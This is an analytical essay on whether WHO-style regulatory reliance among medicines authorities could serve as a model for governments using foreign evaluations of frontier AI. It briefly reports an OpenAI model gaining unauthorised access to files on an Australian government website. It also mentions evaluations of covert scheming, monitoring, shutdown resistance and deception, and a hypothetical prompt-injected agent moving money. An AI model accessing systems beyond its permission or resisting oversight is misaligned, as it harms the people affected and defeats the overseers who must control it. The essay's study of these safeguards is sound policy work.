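# Regulatory reliance on stringent medicines authorities as a model for AI evaluation

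## How medicines regulators use each other's reviews, and who tests frontier AI

Regulatory reliance means that a medicines regulator in one country uses another regulator's scientific review to help make its own decision on a product. It is widespread because few countries have the staff to review every new medicine from scratch. Regulators mostly rely on reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Medicines Agency, a few other national regulators, and the World Health Organization (WHO), which assesses some products itself in a process called prequalification. WHO used to call the most trusted national and regional regulators "stringent regulatory authorities", and the phrase is still common.

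Governments have a similar problem with advanced AI. A few companies build the most capable models, a few public bodies can test them for dangerous abilities, and everyone else has to rely on what those companies or bodies report. Medicines regulators have spent more than fifty years working out whose reviews to rely on and on what terms, so their system is an obvious example to consider.

### What a medicines regulator decides, and on what evidence

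A national regulatory authority is the public body that decides whether a company may sell a medicine in a country. This permission is called marketing authorisation, or registration, and granting it is one of eight functions that WHO (2021) lists in its guidance on good reliance practices. The authority also licenses establishments such as factories, inspects them, oversees clinical trials, tests samples in a laboratory, clears individual batches of products such as vaccines, polices the market, and follows up reports of harm (known as vigilance). In a small country, one small office may have to do all of this.

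A manufacturer that wants to sell a new medicine submits a dossier to the authority. The quality section covers what the product contains, how and where the manufacturer makes it, and its shelf life. The non-clinical section reports laboratory and animal studies, many of them on toxicity, and the clinical section reports trials in people. The manufacturer normally runs or pays for these studies. The authority's reviewers check them, question the manufacturer, and weigh the medicine's benefits against its risks for the proposed use. A manufacturer that applies in several countries sends each authority mostly the same dossier, with local additions such as the draft label and data on the product's stability in the local climate.

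The reviewers then write an assessment report, which sets out the evidence and the reasons for their conclusion. Reliance depends heavily on this report, because an approval alone does not show another country why the first one approved the medicine. Many reports have a public version and a fuller version that contains trade secrets and can be difficult to obtain.

A small authority could review the same dossier again, but to do it properly it would need chemists, toxicologists, statisticians, doctors who know the disease, and inspectors who can visit factories abroad, for every class of product that companies might submit. A small market brings in few applications of any one kind, so even well-paid specialists would get little practice. They would also mostly be rereading evidence that another regulator had already reviewed. WHO argues that the authority's staff would do more good on work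 that no foreign regulator can do for them, such as monitoring side effects among local patients and supervising local manufacturers and distributors.

### Reliance and its origins

WHO defines reliance as a practice in which an authority "takes into account and gives significant weight to" another body's assessment when making its own decision, for which it remains accountable. The body that did the original assessment is called the reference authority, and the body that uses it is the relying authority. When a country accepts a foreign decision without further assessment, the practice is called recognition, which usually needs a binding legal basis.

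The oldest example that WHO gives is its own certification scheme for medicines in international trade, which dates from 1969. The exporting country's authority issues certificates that the importing country's authority can rely on. A country that wants to issue certificates declares that it has an effective authorisation system, manufacturing rules consistent with WHO's, inspectors with the legal power to examine premises and take samples, access to an independent laboratory, and a way of warning others about defective products. Self-declaration is a fairly weak basis for trust, and WHO has since begun to assess regulators itself.

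The European Union went further in 1995 with its mutual recognition procedure for marketing authorisations among member states. Inspectorates in many countries have also shared the results of factory inspections for years.

Regulators in rich countries practise reliance too. When WHO surveyed regulators for the International Pharmaceutical Regulators Programme, it found the practice broadly accepted and widely used, "especially among well resourced regulatory authorities". WHO promotes reliance and so has an interest in that finding, but it is plausible because rich authorities also have backlogs and can more easily judge the quality of a foreign review.

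### What it means to test a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike a medicine, it has no stated use and dose for which a reviewer could weigh benefit against risk. Millions of people with very different intentions may use the same model to draft letters, write software or ask about chemistry. Much of the government testing so far has therefore focused on the narrower question of whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a chemical weapon. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations.

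In a recent example from the United States, the company Scale AI built a chemistry test called DualChem with the government's testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a substance. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models still answered most of the questions they flagged as potentially dangerous. These are the company's own figures, and a score on a question set does not establish that a novice could produce a weapon. The results do address both what a model can do and whether its safeguards (the filters, refusals and access limits that developers place on or around it) stop it from doing so for the wrong person, which are the two things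 an evaluator usually wants to know.

Evaluators prefer to measure a model's abilities without its safeguards, since a refusal can hide what the model can do. They also need a test harness (the software, tools and settings used to run the model), and the result can depend heavily on it.

AI evaluation differs from medicines review in two ways that already matter. A medicines reviewer mostly examines evidence that the manufacturer has produced, whereas an AI evaluator often produces the evidence, so a government that used a foreign evaluator's findings would be relying on that evaluator's experiments as well as its judgement. Secrecy also matters more in AI testing. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that governments need their own tests that models have not been exposed to, because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, scoring well on those questions without being equally good at the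 underlying task. Medicines regulators do not have this problem, since publishing a clinical trial's plan does not change how the drug acts on the body.

### Who does the testing, and on what terms

Developers test their own models first, and several have tied release decisions to internal capability thresholds (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*). The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, to evaluate them under standardised protocols. Article 92 also allows the European Commission to evaluate such a model itself and to request access to do so. The British and American testing bodies lack this kind of legal power.

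Private evaluators work by agreement with the developers. In November 2026 OpenAI named four that would work inside its laboratories, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training. Depending on the task, the four may see source code, training data and saved versions of unreleased models. This access is perhaps deeper than some governments have, but OpenAI grants it and decides what each evaluation needs. Dave and colleagues also raise the familiar concern about conflicts of interest when evaluators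 take money from the firms they evaluate.

AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. Britain set up the first prominent one, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023, around the time of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, published half a year later, records that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed to give the British government's institute access to their latest models before release. The commitment was voluntary and still is.

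The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which by November 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It too works through agreements, which it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. They provide for tests before and after release, and Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. The centre's budget is small for its task, at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's, based on figures in Associated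 Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second voluntary American channel. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release plans should allow for up to 30 days of government access. The tests include classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency administers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A foreign government hoping to use American results could therefore read neither the benchmarks nor the rules for applying them.

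Voluntary access also proved easy to interrupt. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico story summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report ran in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had by then not supplied its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model to the institute. It is not certain that the White House request caused the refusal. The institute's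 director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Even so, the institute could not count on access to the next model, although it is the best-funded government body of its kind in the world and Britain has close intelligence ties to Washington.

Most countries have neither a body that can test a frontier model nor any step at which the government approves one. The international network of AI institutes began in 2024 with ten members, including the European Union, and Kenya was the only one from Africa, according to the list in CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Even member countries cannot necessarily test the most capable models. Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026) finds that AI assurance more broadly, the work of assessing whether AI systems deserve trust, has also developed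 mainly in advanced economies, while some of the largest markets for AI are in developing ones.

A country with no approval step for AI models is still exposed to their risks. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Refusing to approve the model would not have protected the website, whereas a country that refuses to register a medicine can at least keep it out of its pharmacies.

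### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Policy researchers have compared AI models with medicines since at least 2023. That year, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *Safe before sale* that developers of large general-purpose models should have to satisfy a regulator at set points before and after release, with the burden of proof on the developer. The AI Now Institute, an American policy group, stressed the FDA's power to keep a product off the market until the company has produced evidence about it in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024).

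In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that new models might go through a process so that they are "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). But the June order states that it should not be read as creating a pre-release vetting or licensing regime, as the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, noted. Cato opposes pre-approval altogether, arguing that an AI version of the FDA would probably punish companies out of political favouritism.

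All of this concerns an agency that approves products. Little has been written about reliance, in which other countries use such an agency's work. Granados Hernández, in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, comes fairly close to addressing this. She argues that governments will need an independent appraisal when the next AI crisis comes and that London is for now the best place to conduct it, but she does not say how another government would use the result. Others have suggested that AI institutes divide the testing among themselves, which helps countries that already test. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November 2026 that he was opening up the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. He did not specify whether that would mean training, joint tests or copies of the institute's findings,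 and only the last would resemble reliance. Nobody appears to have published a detailed scheme in which a government without a testing body receives an institute's full report on a model and then makes its own decision.

One likely reason is that such a government has no decision to make. A medicines authority that relies on the FDA already has an application to decide and a law that bars the sale until it does, and the manufacturer has a strong reason to cooperate. For AI, a government would first have to pick a decision it controls, such as whether its ministries and power grid operators may use a given model, and ask for evidence at that point. That seems feasible even for a small country. Getting the evidence is harder, because developers decide who may test their models, and since September 2026 the US government has claimed a say in that too.

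## The WHO principles of reliance and the decision a country keeps

WHO assumes in its guidance on reliance that the relying country makes its own decision and answers for the result, even if the foreign reviewers made a mistake. It gives six principles for reliance, adapted from an earlier set for regulators in the Americas: universality, sovereignty of decision-making, transparency, respect of national and regional legal bases, consistency, and competence. The principles are advisory, but they give a fairly clear idea of what a government would need before it could use someone else's tests of an AI model.

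### The six principles

Sovereignty of decision-making means that the national authority chooses whether and how to rely on others. It can turn down a medicine that its reference authority approved, or approve it for fewer patients. Eglovitch (2024), in *UK's MHRA approves first drug under international recognition procedure*, reported that Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can approve a medicine in 60 to 110 days if a regulator it trusts has already done so, but keeps the final say. Despite its name, the procedure is reliance in WHO's terms rather than recognition.

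Sovereignty over the decision to use an AI model means little unless the government can refuse the model. A ministry that has built its services around one company's model may find it too expensive to switch, whatever a foreign evaluator reports. A ministry would do better to ask for the evaluation before it signs the contract.

Reliance also needs a legal basis. WHO would like governments to write it into law and policy, but if the law doesn't mention it, an authority may adopt reliance by interpreting its existing rules, as long as they don't forbid it. This helps with AI because few countries have a statute on approving models, but most have public purchasing rules that let the buyer ask for evidence. A government might still struggle to defend a refusal in court if its reasons came from a foreign report that it could not disclose.

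Universality means that reliance is for every authority, rich or poor. Some authorities have the right experts but too few of them, and others have none. In AI, even a government with excellent testers may have to rely on others. Britain would have had to do so for Claude Mythos 5.1 because its institute did not receive the model.

For transparency, WHO asks a relying authority to explain whom it relies on and why, and recommends that it publish a list of its reference authorities with the criteria for choosing them. Authorities that want others to rely on them should publish their assessment reports in a common language. A government could easily publish such a list for AI evaluators, but it would find its choice harder to explain if it relied on the classified American benchmarks, because it could not show its own public what they measure.

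A relying government would also want to know what else the evaluator is trying to achieve. When Australia's regulator, the TGA, compares foreign regulators of medical devices, it asks whether they also pursue aims that Australian law leaves out, such as industry development. The American testing centre's new name gives it the task of advancing innovation, so a foreign government could fairly ask whether the people who run its tests also have to promote AI companies, even if its tests are sound.

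Consistency requires an authority to define the categories of products for which it relies on others, and to treat every product in a category alike. For AI, this would stop a government from demanding an independent evaluation of a foreign model while waiving it for a domestic one, or from citing foreign findings only when they support what it already wanted to do. The categories probably have to be defined by how a model is used. An official can apply a category such as "any model that an agency connects to citizens' tax records", and it does not go out of date when a developer releases a new version.

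Under the WHO principles, the reference authority needs a sound quality system and has to work to international standards. The relying authority needs senior staff who can interpret foreign findings for local conditions, as well as experts for the work it still does alone. Between the 2020 draft and the final text, WHO added a warning that reliance does not remove the need for a capable national regulator. It also expects reliance to cost money at first, for training, new procedures and perhaps new legislation.

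A government without an AI testing body would therefore still need a few people who can read an evaluation critically. They would have to notice, for instance, if the evaluators had only a few days with the model or tested it without the internet access it will have in the ministry. A handful of specialists could do this for far less than a laboratory would cost, but they might not stay competent without running tests themselves.

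### Four levels of reliance

WHO uses marketing authorisation to illustrate four levels of reliance, which involve increasing amounts of work for the relying authority.

The lightest level of reliance is to verify sameness. The authority checks that the product is essentially the one the reference authority assessed, by comparing details such as composition, strength, manufacturing process and ingredient suppliers. It does not reassess benefit and risk. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority does this for changes to medicines already on its market. A company can use a faster route if one of the authority's five reference agencies has approved an identical change, and it must supply proof of that approval and the approved label. WHO's final text, unlike the draft, states that the sameness check is part of every level.

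At the next level the authority also confirms that the foreign findings apply in its own country. Patients there may have other illnesses or take other medicines alongside the new one, and a tablet that keeps well in a temperate climate may spoil in a hot, humid one. If such differences could change the balance of benefit and risk, WHO expects the manufacturer to provide evidence about them.

An abridged assessment goes further, with the authority's own reviewers examining data on quality, safety and efficacy and using the reference authority's report to inform their work. In a joint assessment, two or more authorities work on the same application, either by discussing a review that one of them has drafted or by dividing up the dossier. WHO expects all four to be faster than an ordinary review, but tells authorities to allow enough time to read the foreign assessment properly.

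For a government without AI testers, confirming local applicability is probably the most useful of these. Suppose an AI institute has tested a model as a chatbot, in English, and found that it reliably refuses dangerous requests. A bank in Nairobi that wants the same model to answer customers in Swahili and move money between accounts learns little from that result. Officials can spot the difference without a laboratory by asking which languages the institute used and what tools the model had. They can then require the supplier to provide the missing evidence, much as WHO would have a manufacturer supply stability data for the local climate.

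An abridged assessment would be more demanding, since officials would have to review records of the model's behaviour and judge whether the evaluators had drawn the right conclusions. Joint assessment would also need the developer's agreement.

### Chains of reliance

A country may want to rely on an authority that itself relied on another. WHO's draft *Good reliance practices in regulatory decision-making for medical products*, circulated for comment in August 2020, contained a principle against this. Under this principle, authorities should use the original assessment, with "no reliance on a fully relied upon outcome". In the final text, WHO still recommends using the original assessment but accepts that an authority may sometimes rely on a decision that came from reliance. WHO gives no reason for the change. Perhaps a strict rule would have prevented useful arrangements, such as a small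 state following a regional recommendation that drew on a European review.

The MHRA kept the strict rule that the reference regulator must have carried out its own full review. Its *International recognition procedure* excludes foreign assessments that rest on reliance or recognition. The MHRA's *International recognition procedure supplementary information* also requires the assessment package to be complete, in English and unredacted except for personal information.

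One danger of chains is that they make a single review look like several. Suppose any competent reviewer has a one in ten chance of missing a particular defect. If two authorities review the medicine separately and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss the defect is one in a hundred. If the second simply follows the first, the chance stays at one in ten, but a third country sees two approvals and may feel twice as confident.

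Chains of reliance also lose information. The original reviewers may have approved a medicine with reservations about elderly patients or about one factory. Each authority that passes on only the decision makes the next one less likely to hear of those reservations, or to learn promptly when the original reviewers change their minds.

AI evaluations could easily be passed on this way. An institute might test an early version of a model for a week and report that it found no serious ability to help with cyberattacks, while warning that a longer test could give a different answer. The developer mentions the test in its safety report, a software company that builds on the model cites the developer, and the company's brochure tells a procurement officer that the product was "independently tested". Nobody in this invented example has lied, but the warning never reaches the officer. A relying government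 should therefore insist on the evaluator's own report, with the date, the model version and the test conditions. Even that report may repeat the developer's results, so officials would need to know which experiments the evaluator ran itself.

### What a government can decide about an AI model

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what decisions are available to governments. It covers 19 countries and the European Union, none of which is home to a frontier developer by the paper's definition, and codes 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills as they stood on 30 July 2026. The sample was chosen deliberately, so it does not represent the whole world. The paper also excludes defence and national security, so it omits some important decisions, such as barring a model from military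 networks.

The simplest decision is what the government buys. Japan's 2026 guideline on government procurement of generative AI uses check sheets that set testing requirements for suppliers. Officials verify the system before release and again after a major update to the model. The guideline isn't legally enforceable, but companies that want the contract have a good reason to comply, and a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Under a rule of this kind, officials could immediately start accepting an AI institute's report as evidence, though the rule would cover only companies that sell to the government.

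Governments also decide how their own staff and services use AI. In the Australian state of New South Wales, agencies must use an assessment framework to check whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. Brazil's National Council of Justice requires audits of the impact assessments for AI in the courts, and gives the judiciary 72 hours to report adverse events involving generative AI. These rules work wherever the developer is based because they govern the state's own use of AI.

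Sector regulators can reach private companies that they already supervise. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Although this is formally guidance, an institution that ignores it risks losing its licence. Schwab and colleagues found 55 recommendations in their sample that an authority had the power to enforce, 15 of which came from four documents by financial regulators. However, a bank supervisor has no authority over hospitals or social media companies, and its rules might not require banks to report an AI failure.

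Putting conditions on the developers themselves is much rarer. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>, and the model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. Schwab and colleagues state in their summary that nobody outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers, but they count the Korean law as one in their detailed findings. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had drafted such duties but not enacted them by July.

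Finally, a government may restrict a model or remove it from the market, if the law allows. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to require a developer to reduce a risk, limit a model's availability or withdraw the model. Schwab and colleagues found bodies with a mandate to evaluate AI in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions, but only the AI Office had the power to act on its findings. EU law also provides for the Office to assess certain systems built on general-purpose models before they go on sale, the closest equivalent in the sample to approving a medicine.

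A government can most easily start using foreign evaluations in purchasing and public services, where it needs no new power over the developer. But it would have to be careful about the evidence it accepted. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation in the sample, 90 allow or require organisations to assess themselves, and in most cases the text names a kind of test without defining a passing result. A country that copied these rules could end up relying on the developer's opinion of its own product.

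### Attackers in other countries

All of these decisions mainly affect what happens inside the country, and this is the biggest difficulty with the comparison to medicines. Keeping a medicine out of a country's pharmacies protects its patients, whatever other countries sell. But someone abroad who wants to use an AI model to attack the country's hospitals only needs access to the model where they live, even if the country itself has banned it. If the developer has released the model's weights for anyone to download, even the developer cannot take it back. A ban might leave the country slightly worse off, because its own security teams would lose a tool that the attackers still have.

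A large market might be able to change the model for everyone, though Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether the EU can. Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would be costly for the developers who signed it. Christoph replies, in effect, that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give Europeans more documentation, although he allows that requirements for frontier models may eventually force changes to the model. Whether people outside the EU benefit depends on what the regulator demands. Removing a dangerous ability in training would protect people everywhere, but a better risk report for European customers would do nothing about an attacker in a third country. A small country has little of this influence on its own.

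Many of the harms people worry about depend on local deployment. A model can wrongly reject applications for disability benefit only if a welfare office uses it. A medical chatbot can give bad advice in a clinic only if the clinic uses it, and an AI agent can delete a city's water records only if someone gives it permission to edit them. Local decisions can even limit some attacks from abroad. If a stranger emails an agent hidden instructions to transfer money, the bank can prevent the loss by not letting the agent make transfers. In all these cases, a government that refuses a model or limits what it may do protects people much as a medicines regulator does.

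Most governments in the survey already concentrate on local use. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 concern a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful result. Anton Leicht, whose argument they discuss, thinks that countries without frontier developers should concentrate on deployment because they have little hope of controlling development in the United States. That seems right as advice on where a small country's effort will achieve most. But it does not reduce the other risks, and good procurement will not do much to reassure someone who thinks that engineered pandemics are the main danger from AI.

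A foreign evaluation that arrives early enough can still warn a country about dangers it cannot keep out. A government that learns a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in common software can tell its hospitals and power companies to install updates sooner. It would be relying on the foreign evaluation to make a decision about its own defences, which requires no power over the model.

However, the tests that AI institutes run do not match the decisions most of these governments have to make. The institutes' dangerous-capability evaluations are most useful to a country for understanding what attackers elsewhere might do. A health ministry wants to know whether a model gives sound advice in the local language and stays within its permissions. Some of the institutes' work on safeguards is relevant to both concerns. Tests of whether a model resists shutdown would be too, although Schwab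 and colleagues found only two jurisdictions whose rules mention them. WHO's principles therefore seem to suit AI quite well when a government is deciding about domestic use, but someone will have to produce more of the evidence for those decisions. A shared evaluation can at most give a relying country time to prepare for an attacker abroad.

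## Reliance compared with mutual recognition

Recognition goes further than reliance because the country accepts the foreign decision itself. WHO says the country should have evidence that the foreign authority's requirements are strict enough to meet the country's own.

Mutual recognition usually also requires the two sides to show that their regulatory systems are equivalent. They can point to similar laws, shared international standards, experience of using each other's assessments, or exchanges of staff. Governments may then write the arrangement into a treaty, which WHO warns takes considerable time and resources. WHO's *Guidance on good practices for desk assessment of compliance* (2018) adds that these agreements may require inspectorates at the same level of development. Mutual recognition is therefore mostly an exchange between regulators with similar capabilities, and a country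 without AI testers would have little to offer in return.

### Binding recognition inside the EU

Dorigo, Eliantonio and Lanceiro note in *The Principle of Mutual Recognition in European Administrative Law* that lawyers often trace mutual recognition to *Cassis de Dijon*, a case about liquor. The Court of Justice held that goods lawfully made and sold in one member state should be allowed into the others. The EU has a detailed procedure for medicines, which carry more risk than liquor.

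The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), as later amended, sets deadlines for each step in authorising a medicine in several member states. A company chooses one member state as the reference and sends the same dossier to every member state where it wants to sell the medicine. If the reference state has already authorised the medicine, it has 90 days to write or update its assessment report. The other states then have 90 days to approve the report, the label and the information for doctors and patients, and another 30 to issue their own authorisations. If no state has authorised the medicine, the reference state has 120 days to draft the report, and the others see the draft before any state decides whether to authorise the medicine.

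A state can refuse recognition only if it sees a potential serious risk to public health. The European Commission's *Guideline on the definition of a potential serious risk to public health* (2006) defines this as a significant probability that a serious hazard from the medicine, in its proposed use, will affect public health. Serious hazards include death, hospitalisation, lasting disability and birth defects. The objecting state isn't supposed to ask whether the first assessment could have been better, and a difference in national scientific requirements is not enough to justify refusal. But it may argue that the trials do not support the claimed benefit or that the label would mislead doctors, so a state determined to object still has a fair amount of scope to do so.

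Suppose Denmark has authorised a medicine and Portugal objects. Portugal explains its reasons to the company and the other states, and a coordination group with one representative per member state has 60 days to reach agreement. If it fails, a scientific committee of the European Medicines Agency normally gives an opinion within another 60 days. The Commission then drafts a decision, gives the member states 22 days to comment, and adopts a final version. If every step takes its full time and the company does not ask the committee to re-examine its opinion, Portugal has to comply about seven months after it objected.

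The final decision binds both countries. Portugal may have to authorise a medicine that its own experts rejected, and Denmark may have to revoke an authorisation it has granted. In an emergency a state can suspend a medicine on its own territory, but it must give its reasons by the next working day, and the suspension lasts only until the EU reaches a definitive decision. These rules will change somewhat. The EU published a new medicines law on 3 December 2026 that will apply from December 2028, according to HealthStat.gr's *Δημοσιεύτηκε η νέα φαρμακευτική νομοθεσία στην Ευρώπη* (2026).

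Member states can accept losing such a dispute because they share the law that reviewers apply, a court that interprets it and a body that settles disagreements. The Commission's guideline justifies recognition on the ground that EU law fully harmonises the standards for quality, safety and efficacy. No group of countries outside the EU has comparable shared law on frontier models. The AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models for the whole EU, so member states have no national approvals to recognise.

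### Sharing inspections and audits

The EU's agreements with non-EU countries often cover something narrower than approval. WHO lists EU agreements with Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the United States that cover inspections.

The EU's agreement with the United States took more than 20 years. The two sides signed a first version in 1998, but its part on medicines never fully took effect. They began again in 2014, when FDA staff started to observe European inspectorates auditing one another, and agreed a new text in 2017. The EU accepted the FDA's inspections that year. The FDA assessed each member state's inspectorate separately and did not accept the last one, Slovakia's, until July 2019.

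Each side now normally uses the other's inspection reports for factories in that side's territory instead of sending its own inspectors, although it may still inspect if it sees a reason to. The agreement excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs, and the 2017 text left vaccines and medicines made from plasma for a later decision. The agreement does not cover the approval of medicines, so the FDA and the European Medicines Agency each still review new drugs.

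Both inspection systems were well staffed and did much the same job under similar manufacturing rules, yet the second attempt alone took five years. Two AI institutes seeking mutual recognition would start with much less in common. They would have to agree on what a competent evaluation looks like before either could audit the other.

In the Medical Device Single Audit Program, the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States jointly supervise private organisations that audit device manufacturers' quality management systems. These systems are how a company controls its designs, production and handling of complaints. The auditors check the company against an international standard, ISO 13485, and against the extra requirements of each participating country where it sells. Each regulator then applies its own law to the same report, which does not itself approve any device.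 Canada requires the audit for all but the lowest-risk devices, while the FDA accepts it in place of routine inspections but can still send inspectors when it suspects a problem.

Before the programme could start, the regulators needed a common audit standard, an agreed way to grade failings, and staff to check the auditors' work. These checks are important because the manufacturers pay the auditors, who may be reluctant to upset a client.

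Governments could set up a joint audit programme for AI without agreeing on which models are safe. They would agree on who may audit a developer's safety procedures, and each would read the same report. Developers such as OpenAI now pick their own outside evaluators. Under a joint programme, governments would decide who qualifies and could remove auditors that were too lenient. Developers would still have to agree to the audits unless a government made them compulsory, as Canada did for medical devices. A company can also carry out every test it promised, pass the audit, and still release a dangerous model.

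### Accepting the data and judging the risk

Since 1981, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data, under which countries accept each other's safety tests on chemicals, including the laboratory and animal studies for medicines. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow a chemical. If a German laboratory has tested a pesticide for liver damage in rats, Japan cannot make the company repeat the study, but it can still conclude from the same results that the pesticide is too dangerous for its farms.

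The scheme has two main conditions. The laboratory must follow the OECD's test guidelines, which cover, for example, how many animals to use and how long to dose them. It must also follow good laboratory practice, a quality system for how laboratories plan, perform, monitor, record, archive and report studies. The FDA introduced rules of this kind in the 1970s after its inspectors found careless and even fabricated work in laboratories that tested products for industry. Each participating government inspects the laboratories in its own country, and teams from other countries check how well it does this. India and South Africa, which are not OECD members, also participate.

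The scheme's main benefit is that companies run fewer duplicate studies and use fewer animals. It does much less for a government with no toxicologists, because someone still has to work out what the results mean for its farmers and patients.

### Recognition without a treaty

A country can also recognise foreign decisions without asking for anything in return. Mexico's health regulator does this for marketing authorisations from certain reference authorities, according to WHO. Unilateral recognition avoids years of mutual assessment, but it does not oblige the foreign authority to consider Mexican patients.

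Britain's International Recognition Procedure, which opened in January 2024, is also one-sided. The MHRA accepts applications that build on approvals from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland or the United States. It has 60 days to decide if the foreign approval is at most two years old and the case is fairly simple, and 110 days for older approvals, up to ten years old, and for harder cases such as gene therapies. The MHRA could open this route without proving equivalence to anyone because it can still refuse applications and has its own reviewers to spot a weak assessment.

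A small country cannot rely on foreign approvals for AI as Mexico does for medicines, because the British and American institutes test models but do not approve them. The closest thing to a decision that another country could recognise is an order from the EU's AI Office to restrict or withdraw a model. A country outside the EU could require in its purchasing rules that ministries stop using any model under such an order. This would cost almost nothing but would help only with models the AI Office had already acted against.

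### Proposals for AI

The EU AI Act already provides for a limited kind of mutual recognition. Some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric systems, may need a check by an independent organisation, called a notified body, before they go on sale. Article 39 allows an organisation in a non-EU country to do this check if the EU has an agreement with that country and the organisation meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. According to the Act's preamble, the Commission should pursue such agreements.

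Article 39 does not cover general-purpose models. Notified bodies assess high-risk systems, whereas developers of the most powerful general-purpose models evaluate their own models under the AI Office's supervision. With the right agreement, an American or Kenyan organisation could therefore certify a biometric system built on a frontier model, but not the model itself. Foreign evaluators are more likely to have a role under Article 92, which lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Acting on their findings would still be up to the Commission.

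In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal for an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies or models, for how well they oversee AI. Participating countries would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries. This resembles the FDA's assessment of whole inspectorates instead of individual factories, but adds a trade penalty. The scheme would have little effect on frontier models without the cooperation of the United States and China, and neither currently seems likely to let foreign assessors grade its oversight.

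*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, makes a more modest proposal. It calls for countries to coordinate their evaluations to produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence", which is closer to accepting data than to recognising decisions. The report's contributors include Chinese companies and state bodies as well as Western academics. Its findings suggest that even this coordination is far off. Of the 24 countries it assessed from public information up to August 2026, most were relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance.

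AI testing meets few of the conditions that the medicines, device and chemicals schemes needed at the start. Several governments have capable testers, and EU law requires developers to evaluate their models. But evaluators have no agreed test methods like the OECD's guidelines, no government inspects their work as it would inspect a toxicology laboratory, and no country is required to accept another's results.

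### Whether data is the better thing to accept

Accepting data seems the closer precedent for AI, mainly because governments will use the same result for different decisions. Suppose an institute finds that a model can break into a simulated company network in three attempts out of ten. A tax office might keep the model away from its internal systems, while a power company's regulator might order faster software updates without taking a view on the model. Both need to know what the institute did, which version of the model it tested, and how much effort it put in, but they don't need it to say whether the model is acceptable.

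A government could also accept data while keeping full control over its decision. Evaluators could adopt something like good laboratory practice before anyone agrees on a standard set of tests. They would write down the plan before starting, keep every run, including failed ones, and record the test harness and the time spent. An inspector could then check whether the report matched the records.

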